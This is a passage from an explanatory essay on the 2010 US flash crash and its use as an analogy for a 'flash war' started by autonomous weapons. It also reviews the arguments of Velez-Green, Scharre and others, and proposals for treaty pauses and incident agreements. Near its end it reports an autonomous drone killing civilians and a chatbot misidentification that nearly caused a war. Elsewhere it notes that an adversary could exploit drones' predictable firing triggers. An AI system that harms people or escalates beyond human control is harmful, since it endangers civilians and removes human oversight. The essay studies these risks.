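# The financial flash crash as an analogy for accidental war

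## The crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices followed by a quick recovery. The best-known one hit US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indexes that had been drifting down all day lost more than 5% in about five minutes, and a few well-known shares sold for a penny. Roughly half an hour after the trouble began, most prices were back near where they had started. Computer programs did much of the trading, reacting to each other's orders in thousandths of a second.

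Since 2015, writers on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) have used the 2010 crash as a warning. They fear a "flash war", a conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. It would be one form of accidental war, a war that no government decided on. Whether the comparison is sound depends largely on what happened on the afternoon of the crash, which popular accounts get partly wrong.

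The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share markets, investigated the crash. Their staffs published a first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), twelve days after the crash. The final report followed on 30 September, according to the list of documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the final report's chronology at length and adds its own study of the trading records. The regulators drew partly on an early version of that study, so the final report and the paper are not independent sources.

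### How the markets worked

An exchange keeps a list, called an order book, of the waiting offers to buy and sell each product, with their prices and quantities. Traders who can wait add offers at prices they choose, while those who want to trade immediately send market orders, which trade against the best waiting offers on the other side.

Suppose buyers are waiting for 300 contracts at a price of 1,100.00, for 400 at 1,099.75 and for 500 at 1,099.50. A market order to sell 1,000 contracts uses up the first two groups and part of the third, and the price ends half a point lower. Now suppose there are buyers for only 50 contracts at each quarter-point step. The same order goes through twenty steps and the price ends at 1,095.25, more than nine times as far down. Nobody has changed their mind about what the contracts are worth in either case. The two cases differ in liquidity, which is how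 much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers trade with both. They offer to buy at slightly below the going price and sell at slightly above it, and they earn the difference. By 2010, much of this work had passed to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little stock for long. Some market makers in shares had a formal duty to keep offers open at all times. Most high-frequency traders had no such duty, and neither did anyone in the futures market at the center of the crash.

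Firms of this kind can pass a large sale along, but they don't hold much of it. Kirilenko and colleagues added up the holdings of every account that behaved as a go-between in that futures market from 3 to 6 May. The accounts' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the big seller on 6 May had 75,000 to sell.

Those contracts were E-minis, futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. They trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. The holder of an E-mini gains when the index rises and loses when it falls, and the two sides settle in cash, not shares, on fixed dates. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 on the day of the crash, and its price moves in steps of a quarter of a point, or $12.50. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest. Anyone can see how many contracts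 traders are offering to buy or sell at each of the ten price steps above and below the last trade, but not who placed the orders.

People can also bet on the whole index through an exchange-traded fund, which holds a basket of shares and has units that trade all day like an ordinary share. The most important instruments here are the S&P 500 itself, the E-mini, and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. All three should move together because of arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is expensive. If the E-mini drops to 1,090 while the underlying shares still add up to 1,095, a trader can buy E-minis, sell the shares or SPY, and keep the difference when the prices meet. That trade pushes the E-mini up and the shares down.

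Two weeks after the crash, SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) explained in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that investors with a view on the whole market often trade futures first, and that professional traders sell shares as soon as they see futures fall. A burst of futures selling in Chicago therefore causes a burst of share selling in New York within milliseconds, even though no one in New York has learned anything new about the companies concerned.

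Two more kinds of order help explain what happened later that afternoon. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. It then becomes a market order, which takes whatever price is available, so it adds to the selling when the price is already falling. A stub quote is an offer to trade at an absurd price, such as one cent, which a market maker posts to meet a formal duty to keep an offer on the book. Nobody expects to trade at it. But if every serious buyer has gone, it is the best offer left, and a market order to sell will trade at that price.

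### The afternoon in order

All times below are Eastern (New York) time, as in the regulators' final report. Kirilenko and colleagues, quoting that report, mistakenly label its 2:32 p.m. as Central time. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, confirms that the regulators' times are Eastern. It puts the E-mini's low at 13:45:28 Central time, which is 2:45:28 p.m. in New York.

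Traders were nervous well before the crash, mainly about Greece's debts. Insurance against a Greek default had become markedly more expensive since the day before, gold was rising, and shortly after 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. By about 2:30 the VIX, an index that uses option prices to measure how much volatility traders expect over the next month, had risen 22.5% since the morning. At 2:00 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, was about 1.4% below its previous close. The CFTC and SEC staffs called the day up to that point significant but not extraordinary.

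At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling E-minis. The final report did not name the company, but PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) said an Associated Press source had identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company owned a large amount of stock and sold futures to protect itself against a fall, because the futures position gains when the shares lose. It set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. This was the largest one-day net change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

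The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. On a quiet day this rule is cautious, because it keeps the seller's share of trading small. But high trading volume does not guarantee liquidity, and on 6 May volume rose while liquidity disappeared.

According to CME Group, traders exchanged about 74,000 E-minis between 2:30 and 2:35, about 162,000 in the next five minutes, and about 248,000 in the five after that. The program's quota, nine percent of volume, therefore more than tripled, from roughly 6,600 contracts to 14,600 and then 22,300. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. It is disputed whether this selling set off the crash and what part the high-frequency traders played in it.

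The final report lists three groups that bought at first: high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrage traders, who bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares against them. The arbitrage traders thereby spread the selling to the stock market.

Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange was slowing trading in many securities. It briefly switches a share from automatic to manual trading after a sharp price move, and between 2:30 and 3:00 it did this for about 1,000 securities. At 2:37 Nasdaq stopped routing orders to NYSE Arca, the home exchange of nearly all exchange-traded funds. Exchanges may do this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, but NYSE Arca denied having had any fault that warranted it.

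Prices fell sharply a little after 2:40. The Dow stood at 10,445.84 at 2:42 and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes. By 2:45:28 the E-mini order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of what it had held that morning. Over the previous five minutes the market had traded more than 800 contracts a second. At that rate, the remaining offers would have lasted between one and two seconds if no new ones had arrived.

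At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, an automatic safeguard against a cascade of stop-loss orders. The price was 1,056, its low for the day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to climb, followed soon after by SPY. The E-mini had reached 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the big seller's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it probably sold more contracts after the low than before it.

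Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, hit a low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, down 36% from its price at 2:40. The consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the E-mini's turn. CME Group, which owns a futures exchange and so had an interest in blaming the stock market, took this lag as a sign that the fault lay with the stock exchanges and their conflicting rules. The lag itself is not in doubt, and the official figures show it on a larger scale. The exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades made at plainly mistaken prices. Of these, 91 took place between 2:40 and 2:45, 11,446 in the next five minutes, and 4,703 in the five minutes after that.

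These trades were executed against stub quotes. Stop-loss orders, many from retail customers, had turned into market orders when there was almost no one to trade with. More than 7,400 of the cancelled trades were at prices below five cents. Exchange-traded funds fared worst. The exchanges cancelled trades in 227 of the 838 funds, compared with 12 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 and none of the 30 in the Dow. Most bond funds avoided severe falls. A smaller number of securities rose sharply instead, because a market order to buy can be executed against an absurdly high stub quote.

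By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

### How large the fall was

Published accounts often describe the crash as a fall of 9% or 10% in minutes, or of a thousand points on the Dow. These figures are measured from the previous day's close, so they include the decline over a whole day of bad news. The table gives the main readings, with the change from Wednesday's close in brackets. The percentages for the E-mini, and several of those for the Dow, are calculated from the published levels.

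| Time | Dow | E-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 10,712 (−1.4%) | 1,143 (−1.8%) |
| 2:42 | 10,446 (−3.9%) | |
| 2:45:28 | | 1,056, the low (−9.3%) |
| 2:47 | 9,873, the low (−9.2%) | |
| 2:50 | 10,232 (−5.9%) | 1,096 (−5.8%) |
| 2:53 | | 1,118 (−4.0%) |
| 3:00 | 10,405 (−4.3%) | |
| Close | 10,520 (−3.2%) | 1,122.5 (−3.6%) |

The flash crash itself was the drop from 2:42 to 2:47, when the Dow fell 5.5% and the other broad measures fell a little over 5%. It can't be separated perfectly from the day's earlier decline, because the Dow had already lost 2.5 percentage points between 2:00 and 2:42, and the big seller was active for the last ten minutes of that period. But the sudden drop was roughly 5% to 6%.

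The speed of the rebound is also uncertain. Schapiro told the Senate that the Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, which would put it above 10,400 before 2:49. The staffs' report puts the Dow at 10,232 at 2:50, in line with the E-mini at the same minute. Either the index jumped and fell back, or one of the figures is wrong. A recovery over ten or fifteen minutes fits the rest of the record better than one over ninety seconds. By 3:00, the Dow had regained about 93% of what it had lost since 2:42.

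Most individual shares behaved like the indexes. About 86% of US-listed securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. The penny trades were limited to a small part of the market.

*The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, puts the loss of market value at around $1 trillion "at one point". The SEC Historical Society gives the same figure but says the money was gone "for a while". Retellings tend to drop these qualifications. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those nobody sold that day, so most of the lost value returned when prices recovered. The Dow had regained about two thirds of its total fall by the close and ended the day down 3.2%, a smaller loss than it had shown before the plunge began.

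The money that changed hands was far smaller. CFTC and SEC staff counted about $57 billion of trading in shares and funds between 2:40 and 3:00, of which about $38 billion was at prices below those of 2:40. About 98% of those lower-priced trades were within 10% of the 2:40 price. If all of that 98% had traded at 10% below it, sellers would have received a little over $4 billion less than at 2:40 prices, and buyers would have gained as much. The true figure must be well below that, though this estimate leaves out futures and the most extreme trades.

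Some people lost money permanently, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. They let stand about 87,000 trades made at prices 10% to 60% below it.

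## The warning: weapons could escalate as trading programs did

Alexander Velez-Green (2015), then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was among the first to use the term "flash war". He wrote in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* that autonomous weapons could start one much as trading programs had started a flash crash. Defense One published the essay in April 2015, the week governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional arms.

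### Where the idea came from

People worried about this before it had a name. In April 2011, the blog post *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) described how two booksellers' programs had pushed the price of a textbook into the millions. A reader commented that this was like the trading programs that set off market crashes, and hoped it wouldn't happen with weapon systems.

Two years later, campaigners against autonomous weapons made the same connection. In an interview with New Scientist (Makin 2013, *Stop Killer Robots*), Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, used the booksellers as an example of what can go wrong when complex programs interact. He said that escalation becomes especially frightening when autonomous systems face each other. In the same month, Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of the International Committee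 for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), told The Daily Beast (2013) that such systems "can escalate quickly and unpredictably" when they compete. That October, computing experts from 37 countries signed ICRAC's *The Scientists' Call*, which contains a similar warning about devices run by complex algorithms.

Asaro also cited the 2010 crash as a precedent in an undated interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Terminator'*. Elsewhere Asaro described how machines could escalate a conflict without any person deciding to use force. One machine senses a threat and reacts, the other takes the reaction as a threat and reacts in turn, and both call for reinforcements.

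Most of the argument was in place by 2015, but none of these earlier statements uses the term "flash war". Velez-Green may have been the first to bring it into the debate, though someone else could have coined it. The term is still current and appears in the keywords of *AI warfare accelerating beyond human control*, a 2026 opinion piece in Independent Australia.

One can accept the warning without supporting a ban on autonomous weapons. The campaigners Bishop, Asaro and ICRAC wanted a ban, but Velez-Green did not ask for one, and thought the weapons also had "great potential to promote strategic stability". In the essay, Velez-Green asked militaries to consider how a weapon might malfunction, which other autonomous weapons it might meet, and whether to keep a person in the decision as a fail-safe.

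### Two cyber defenses striking back

Velez-Green's main scenario involves computer networks, where attacks already travel at machine speed. Governments and companies were investing in "active cyber defenses", programs that can do more than block an intruder. Some trace an intrusion to its source and attack that source, which is called hacking back.

Suppose two countries have both installed such programs. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information, which is ordinary espionage that governments usually tolerate. B's defenses trace the intrusion and attack A's computers without human approval. A's defenses detect this attack and counterattack in the same way, which triggers another attack from B. Each side's programs are now responding to the other's attacks rather than to the original theft.

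This is a feedback loop, a chain in which each reaction causes the next. If each side answers every attack with one of equal size, the exchange stays at the same level until someone turns it off. Velez-Green gives two reasons the replies might get larger. A rising number of attacks could cross a threshold at which a defense program automatically extends its retaliation to new networks. The fight could also spread because each side brings in new networks to replace those it has lost.

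People who noticed early might still fail to end it, because whichever side stopped first would be exposed to the other.

Velez-Green presented the scenario as hypothetical. Hacking back was neither current nor expected US policy, and Velez-Green called it feasible but "extremely challenging". Part of the challenge is identifying the attacker, since attackers route their work through other people's machines. A program can't spend hours on this during an exchange lasting seconds, but if it skips the step it may strike a third country and widen the conflict, a risk the scenario leaves out.

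### A book about flies

Velez-Green used the booksellers as his example of a loop that did grow. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) had worked out what happened from the prices alone.

The book was *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

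Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest on offer. Eisen's best guess was that bordeebook had no copy. It had a better record with customers, so it could list the book at a markup and, if somebody ordered it, buy profnath's copy and pass it on.

Each round, the rules together multiply bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. After *n* rounds, the price is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*.

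The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first noticed it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. That is 10.78 times the first price, which matches ten rounds of repricing in ten days, each multiplying the price by 1.2684. After the ninth round it would have been about $18.7 million.

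On 19 April somebody noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed, to $134.97. At one round a day, the price would take 51 days to pass $23 million again. If the first climb began at an ordinary price, it probably took about as long, so the loop had been running for weeks before a scientist who needed a copy happened to look.

The price climbed again after the reset. Anderson found it back at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found it at $976.98 two days later. At one round a day, it would have reached only about $382. Apparently someone had corrected the price without removing whatever made it climb.

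The prices kept rising because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen with each round. A maximum price would also have stopped the rise. Victor Rosenman, whose company sold pricing software, told CNN that sellers could easily set one and that leaving it out was a very basic mistake.

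The example therefore fits the warning less well than its popularity suggests. The price changes were hours apart, and either seller could have stopped the loop on any day for weeks, but neither was watching. The many people monitoring markets on 6 May 2010 had only minutes to act. People can lose control of interacting programs through neglect as well as speed, and a rule against very fast weapons would not prevent neglect. Escalating prices are also less harmful than escalating attacks, because a price of $23 million hurts nobody until somebody pays it, whereas every counterattack does damage.

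### The person as a circuit breaker

Velez-Green's remaining cases are the 2010 crash and a false alarm on 26 September 1983. That night the Soviet early-warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, distrusted the new system and doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles. The rules required him to pass on the alert, but he did not, and the system turned out to have malfunctioned.

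The essay contrasts the two events. Any Soviet retaliation had to go through a person, who kept the computers' error from going further. On Wall Street, the programs interacted so fast that they in effect "decided" the outcome themselves. Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading when prices move too far too fast, and Velez-Green wanted a "human circuit breaker" for weapons. The essay concedes that people make terrible mistakes too, citing the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But it argues that having a person at each step gives a military the chance to stop after one tragedy.

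The essay's account of the crash contains errors. It says shares and futures lost nearly 10% "in a matter of minutes", but that figure covers the whole day's decline. It also says the mutual fund's program had orders to sell as fast as possible, when its actual rule was to sell a fixed share of recent trading volume. The second error matters a little, because the actual rule illustrates the danger better. The essay also makes a larger assumption by treating the interaction of automated systems as the established cause of the crash.

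### Accidents that no one can design away

Paul Scharre developed the fullest version of the argument. By early 2016 he directed the CNAS program where Velez-Green had been an intern, so their arguments are closer to one line of thought than to two independent discoveries. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.

Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems that are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning the parts are linked so directly that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can act. The theory holds that serious accidents in such systems may be rare but will happen given enough time. They are "normal" because they result from how the system is built. Better parts and training make them less frequent but do not rule them out.

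The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that sent cooling water to the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but their water couldn't get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag for other equipment covered the control panel light that showed the valve's position. As pressure rose, a release valve opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. A third of the water around the core escaped.

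All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. No single fault was remarkable, and in several of the steps, safety devices worked as designed.

The 2010 crash looks similar in some respects. Arbitrage coupled the Chicago and New York markets tightly, and protective measures, such as the New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns and investors' stop-loss orders, combined in ways nobody had planned.

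Scharre worries about what happens when systems of this kind select targets. The report measures the danger by the damage a weapon could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person can correct it. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon, can circle for more than two and a half hours over a wide area and dive into whatever radar it finds. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find one. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

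Deploying many identical weapons makes this worse, because they share the same software faults. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but a fleet of identical weapons could. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at those rates would mean at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless.

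Up to this point the theory describes one side's weapons going wrong by themselves, as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Scharre connects such failures to war through armed patrols by drones that can return to base. A Harpy can't return, so launching one is already a decision to attack. In a crisis, a government might well send autonomous drones to watch a disputed area, since no pilot would be at risk, and allow them to fire in self-defense if the enemy jammed their radio links. It would then have given the drones the decision to start fighting as well as the choice of targets. A drone might attack a lawful military target when its government wanted no attack at all.

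Normal accident theory gives the warning limited support. It holds that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable in the long run, but it gives no rate, and Scharre says the rate often can't be predicted. The theory is consistent with a flash war expected once in ten years or once in a thousand, and those rates would call for very different policies. Three Mile Island also complicates the case for a human circuit breaker. The people in charge there acted quickly, but they made some mistakes because they couldn't tell what the plant was doing. Scharre accepts that human control has this limit. A person expected to take over a self-driving car at highway speed in heavy traffic has "merely the illusion of control", and a weapon that fires faster than its supervisor can follow poses the same problem. A person can more reliably withhold approval for the next attack, if the weapon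 has to wait for it.

### What an enemy adds

One organization ran Three Mile Island, and its engineers had the plans for the plant, but in a crisis between two opposing forces, no one would control both sides' weapons or have the plans for both. Scharre covers accidents in competitive environments in a separate chapter, and his argument has three parts.

A military can test its drones against each other and against a guess at the enemy's drones, but not against the enemy's actual software, which is secret. The two fleets therefore interact for the first time in a real crisis, and that interaction is what might escalate out of control. Trading firms are secretive too, but their programs interact every working day, and a firm learns from small losses how the others behave. Opposing armed forces rarely get such practice, and people could die when they do.

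An enemy may also cause the failure on purpose. Scharre distinguishes hacking, or breaking into a system, from sending it false data and from exploiting its predictable reactions, which the report calls behavioral hacking. Behavioral hacking needs no break-in. In the booksellers' case, once Eisen and colleagues could predict a seller's next price to five significant digits, they started thinking about how to take advantage of it. Similarly, a third party that wanted two countries to fight might study what makes their drones fire and then create those conditions. This weakens the comparison with accidents, since somebody would have intended the result, but the war would still be accidental for the two governments drawn into it.

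Scharre's later work developed the point about speed most. *Army of None*, Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, has a part titled "Flash War" that begins with a chapter on an arms race in speed and then covers autonomy in cyberspace. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre pointed to stock markets, where a few microseconds can be worth millions of dollars, and to Chinese military academics who expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. On this reasoning, a commander who waits for human approval loses to one who doesn't. Each side may prefer a slower world and still remove its own delays, because it expects the other to do so. Trading firms entered their race in much the same way, and regulators then introduced circuit breakers. Scharre wrote that battlefields lack such fail-safes and that a flash war would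 be "downright disastrous".

Such an escalation is technically possible, but predicting that it will happen means assuming that governments will race for speed. Without that race, governments that understood the danger could keep people in the decision, as Velez-Green recommended. But governments also have incentives to be cautious. A trading firm that is a microsecond late loses the trade, while a government whose drones start a war by mistake may lose far more than it would have lost by firing second, and it knows this in advance. Commanders also dislike weapons that might turn on their own troops, a risk Scharre's report discusses at length. The balance of these pressures probably varies with the weapon. Speed matters much more in missile defense, where a few seconds decide whether a ship survives, than in a border patrol.

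### Later versions

The argument soon spread beyond CNAS. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer brought it into the academic field of strategic stability, the study of whether rivals' weapons tempt them to build more or to strike early. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they imagined two swarms of autonomous weapons monitoring each other at close range during a crisis. If one side's sensors mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, the two swarms could start firing at each other. The swarms would be under a pressure to react at once that traders don't face, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can respond. Traders who suspect trouble can leave the market, as many did on 6 May 2010, which made the crash worse but got them out of danger.

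In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), James Johnson argued that programs that only support commanders' decisions could also be destabilizing, if planners came to see them as a cure for human error and let them replace judgment and empathy. On this view, a government can keep a person in every decision and still lose what made Petrov useful, the readiness to disbelieve the machine.

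In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency project to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, which might later have been able to strike back without human involvement. The leak suggests that a government had considered automatic retaliation, evidence that Velez-Green's cyber scenario had lacked. They argue that if several countries adopted such policies, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before anyone intervened. A leaked plan is weak evidence of what governments would deploy, but it makes the scenario harder to dismiss as fiction.

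Events in 2026 have changed the argument more than any of these papers have. In 2016, Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026, Russian drones flew to the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia entirely beyond their operators' control, with software trained to find fuel canisters. One of them miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The attack shows that armies will send out weapons they can't call back. But it isn't evidence about escalation between machines, because no opposing system set the drones off and the two countries had been at war for years.

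The other case came closer to starting a war and involved no autonomous weapon. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, cites a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". This is the danger Johnson described, because people began to act on the chatbot's error. A flash war also needs a second automated system that responds to the first. This case had none, so it supports the broader fear of accidental war more than the analogy with the crash. It also counts against relying on a human circuit breaker alone.

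### The argument in steps

No single author sets out the whole warning as a chain of premises. Assembled from the versions above, it runs as follows.

1. Automated systems that each follow a sensible rule can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. The crash supports this if the interaction of trading programs helped to cause it. The booksellers support it without that condition.
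2. The reactions can grow with each round. The crash gives partial support, since the mutual fund's program sold more as trading increased, but it is disputed how much of the fall came from such a loop. The booksellers are again the cleaner case.
3. Such an exchange can do great harm before people understand it well enough to step in. The crash supports this strongly. The steepest part of the fall took about five minutes, and the regulators' final report took almost five months.
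4. Opposing armed forces will field systems that use force without asking anyone and that answer each other's actions with more force. This premise is added. Traders react to each other because they share prices and order books, and the crash is no evidence that enemies have a comparable link. Without it, the other premises describe only accidents on one side.
5. Rivalry will keep governments from slowing these systems down or testing them against each other. The crash supports the part about rivalry in general, because trading firms do compete on speed and guard their programs. That governments would behave the same way is added.
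6. Nothing will stop the exchange before it has done damage that no one can undo. This is also added, and here the crash points the other way: an automatic five-second pause came just before the E-mini's recovery. The warning depends on war having no counterpart to the exchange that imposed it.

Conclusion: automated weapons could start or widen a war that no government decided on.

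## Two other readings: copy the market's safeguards, or distrust the comparison

Some writers accept most of this argument but reject its last premise, that nothing will stop the exchange in time. They see the crash as a problem that regulators brought under control and think governments could do the same for weapons. Others doubt that militaries would ever let their weapons interact the way trading firms let their programs.

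### A treaty with an automatic pause

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay addressed to the second Trump administration, sets out one plan for copying the market's safeguards. It is by Kyle Brown, an American infantry officer; Julian Gould, a mathematician who once worked for an investment firm; and Jesse Hamilton, a lecturer in military ethics and former bond trader.

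They share the fear in Velez-Green's Defense One essay but doubt its human circuit breaker, because keeping a person in the decision may only delay escalation. In one of their examples, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land on the Polish-Lithuanian border between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. The system proposes several responses, and the commander has minutes to choose one. That is too little time to check the report or consult existing plans, so approval becomes a formality. They add that people made the 2010 crash worse by selling parts of their portfolios as prices fell.

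They use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why a machine might recommend escalation. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. In an example with invented numbers, neither side loses anything if both hold back. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 3. If both escalate, each loses 2. A system built to win the immediate fight will escalate whatever the other side does, because gaining 1 is better than gaining nothing and losing 2 is better than losing 3. The other side's system, built for the same goal, also escalates, so each side loses 2 instead of nothing. This result depends on the game being played only once and on the systems' narrow goal. Rivals who expect to meet again have a reason to hold back, and a government could design its system to account for the damage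 of a wider war.

After the crash, US exchanges added circuit breakers for individual shares to the market-wide ones they already had. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want a military counterpart. Governments would first agree on a measure of escalation, which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would then require all parties to build an automatic pause into their military AI, including programs that only advise commanders. If the measure rose too fast, every side's systems would suspend or scale back their attacks. Surveillance and reconnaissance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

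They cite as a precedent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. They also suggest that the Pentagon's AI office first simulate escalation to find out whether such a pause would work.

They concede that no central body controls a battlefield, whereas an exchange can stop trading whether or not the traders agree. The treaty would have to make up for this by putting the same rule into everyone's machines. They also concede that an aggressor could get what it wanted while staying below the threshold. They propose designing the measure to register subtler aggression and to let defenders respond in proportion. Even then, defenders might suffer short-term defeats, which the three consider acceptable if this keeps a skirmish from becoming a war.

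The exception for defenders could undo the pause, because in many clashes each government says the other started it. If both may respond in proportion, the exchange continues.

A more basic problem is that Brown, Gould and Hamilton give no formula or threshold for the measure, and the three quantities they suggest change slowly. A pause that began whenever the number of combatants doubled within an hour might catch a border clash in which both sides were sending reinforcements. It would miss Velez-Green's two cyber defenses, which could attack each other thousands of times with no new combatants, no new front in the usual sense and only one type of weapon. To catch a flash war, the measure would have to count something that changes faster, such as attacks per second, and the two sides would often disagree about the count because each sees different attacks. The threshold is also hard to set.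 If it is low, false alarms will stop legitimate defense, and an attacker can use the pause to secure what it has just taken, but raising it means that much of the damage will come before the pause.

The essay's account of the crash is unreliable. It repeats the mistaken claim of a 9% fall within minutes. It also says that regulators found high-frequency trading programs to be the main cause, and then that the definitive cause "remains elusive". These problems need not undermine the plan, which depends only on the claim that automatic pauses calm markets, whatever started the fall.

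### Rules agreed in advance

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has suggested a less ambitious step, an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. He and Scharre described it in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). He proposed it again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), after two years in a senior Pentagon post dealing with emerging technology.

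The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, gave the two navies ways to inform each other of their movements, and committed them to meet regularly. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave near another country's forces. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries might have a hotline for resolving incidents as they happened.

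Such rules are easier to check than a built-in pause, because anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance, while nobody outside a military can see whether the drone's software contains a circuit breaker. Horowitz and Scharre add that a government could act alone by announcing that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon. If every government adopted this rule and every sensor worked, no vessel would fire the first shot. But sensors fail, and the swarm in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, which mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket, would fire first while treating its shot as return fire.

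The record of such agreements is mixed. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The United States and China signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft continued to have incidents. CNAS also recounts how older rules for attacking merchant ships broke down in the First World War, because submarines had to surface to obey the rules and were then easy to sink. Such rules probably last only while obeying them isn't a serious handicap, and a race for speed could make obeying them a handicap.

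An incidents agreement would be most useful before a crisis. It could make a first clash rarer and help a government persuade its rival that a clash was an accident. It could not interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, because people could not use a hotline that quickly. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) nonetheless supports similar measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, on the grounds that most militaries have little experience of operating them.

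### Weapons inside human procedures

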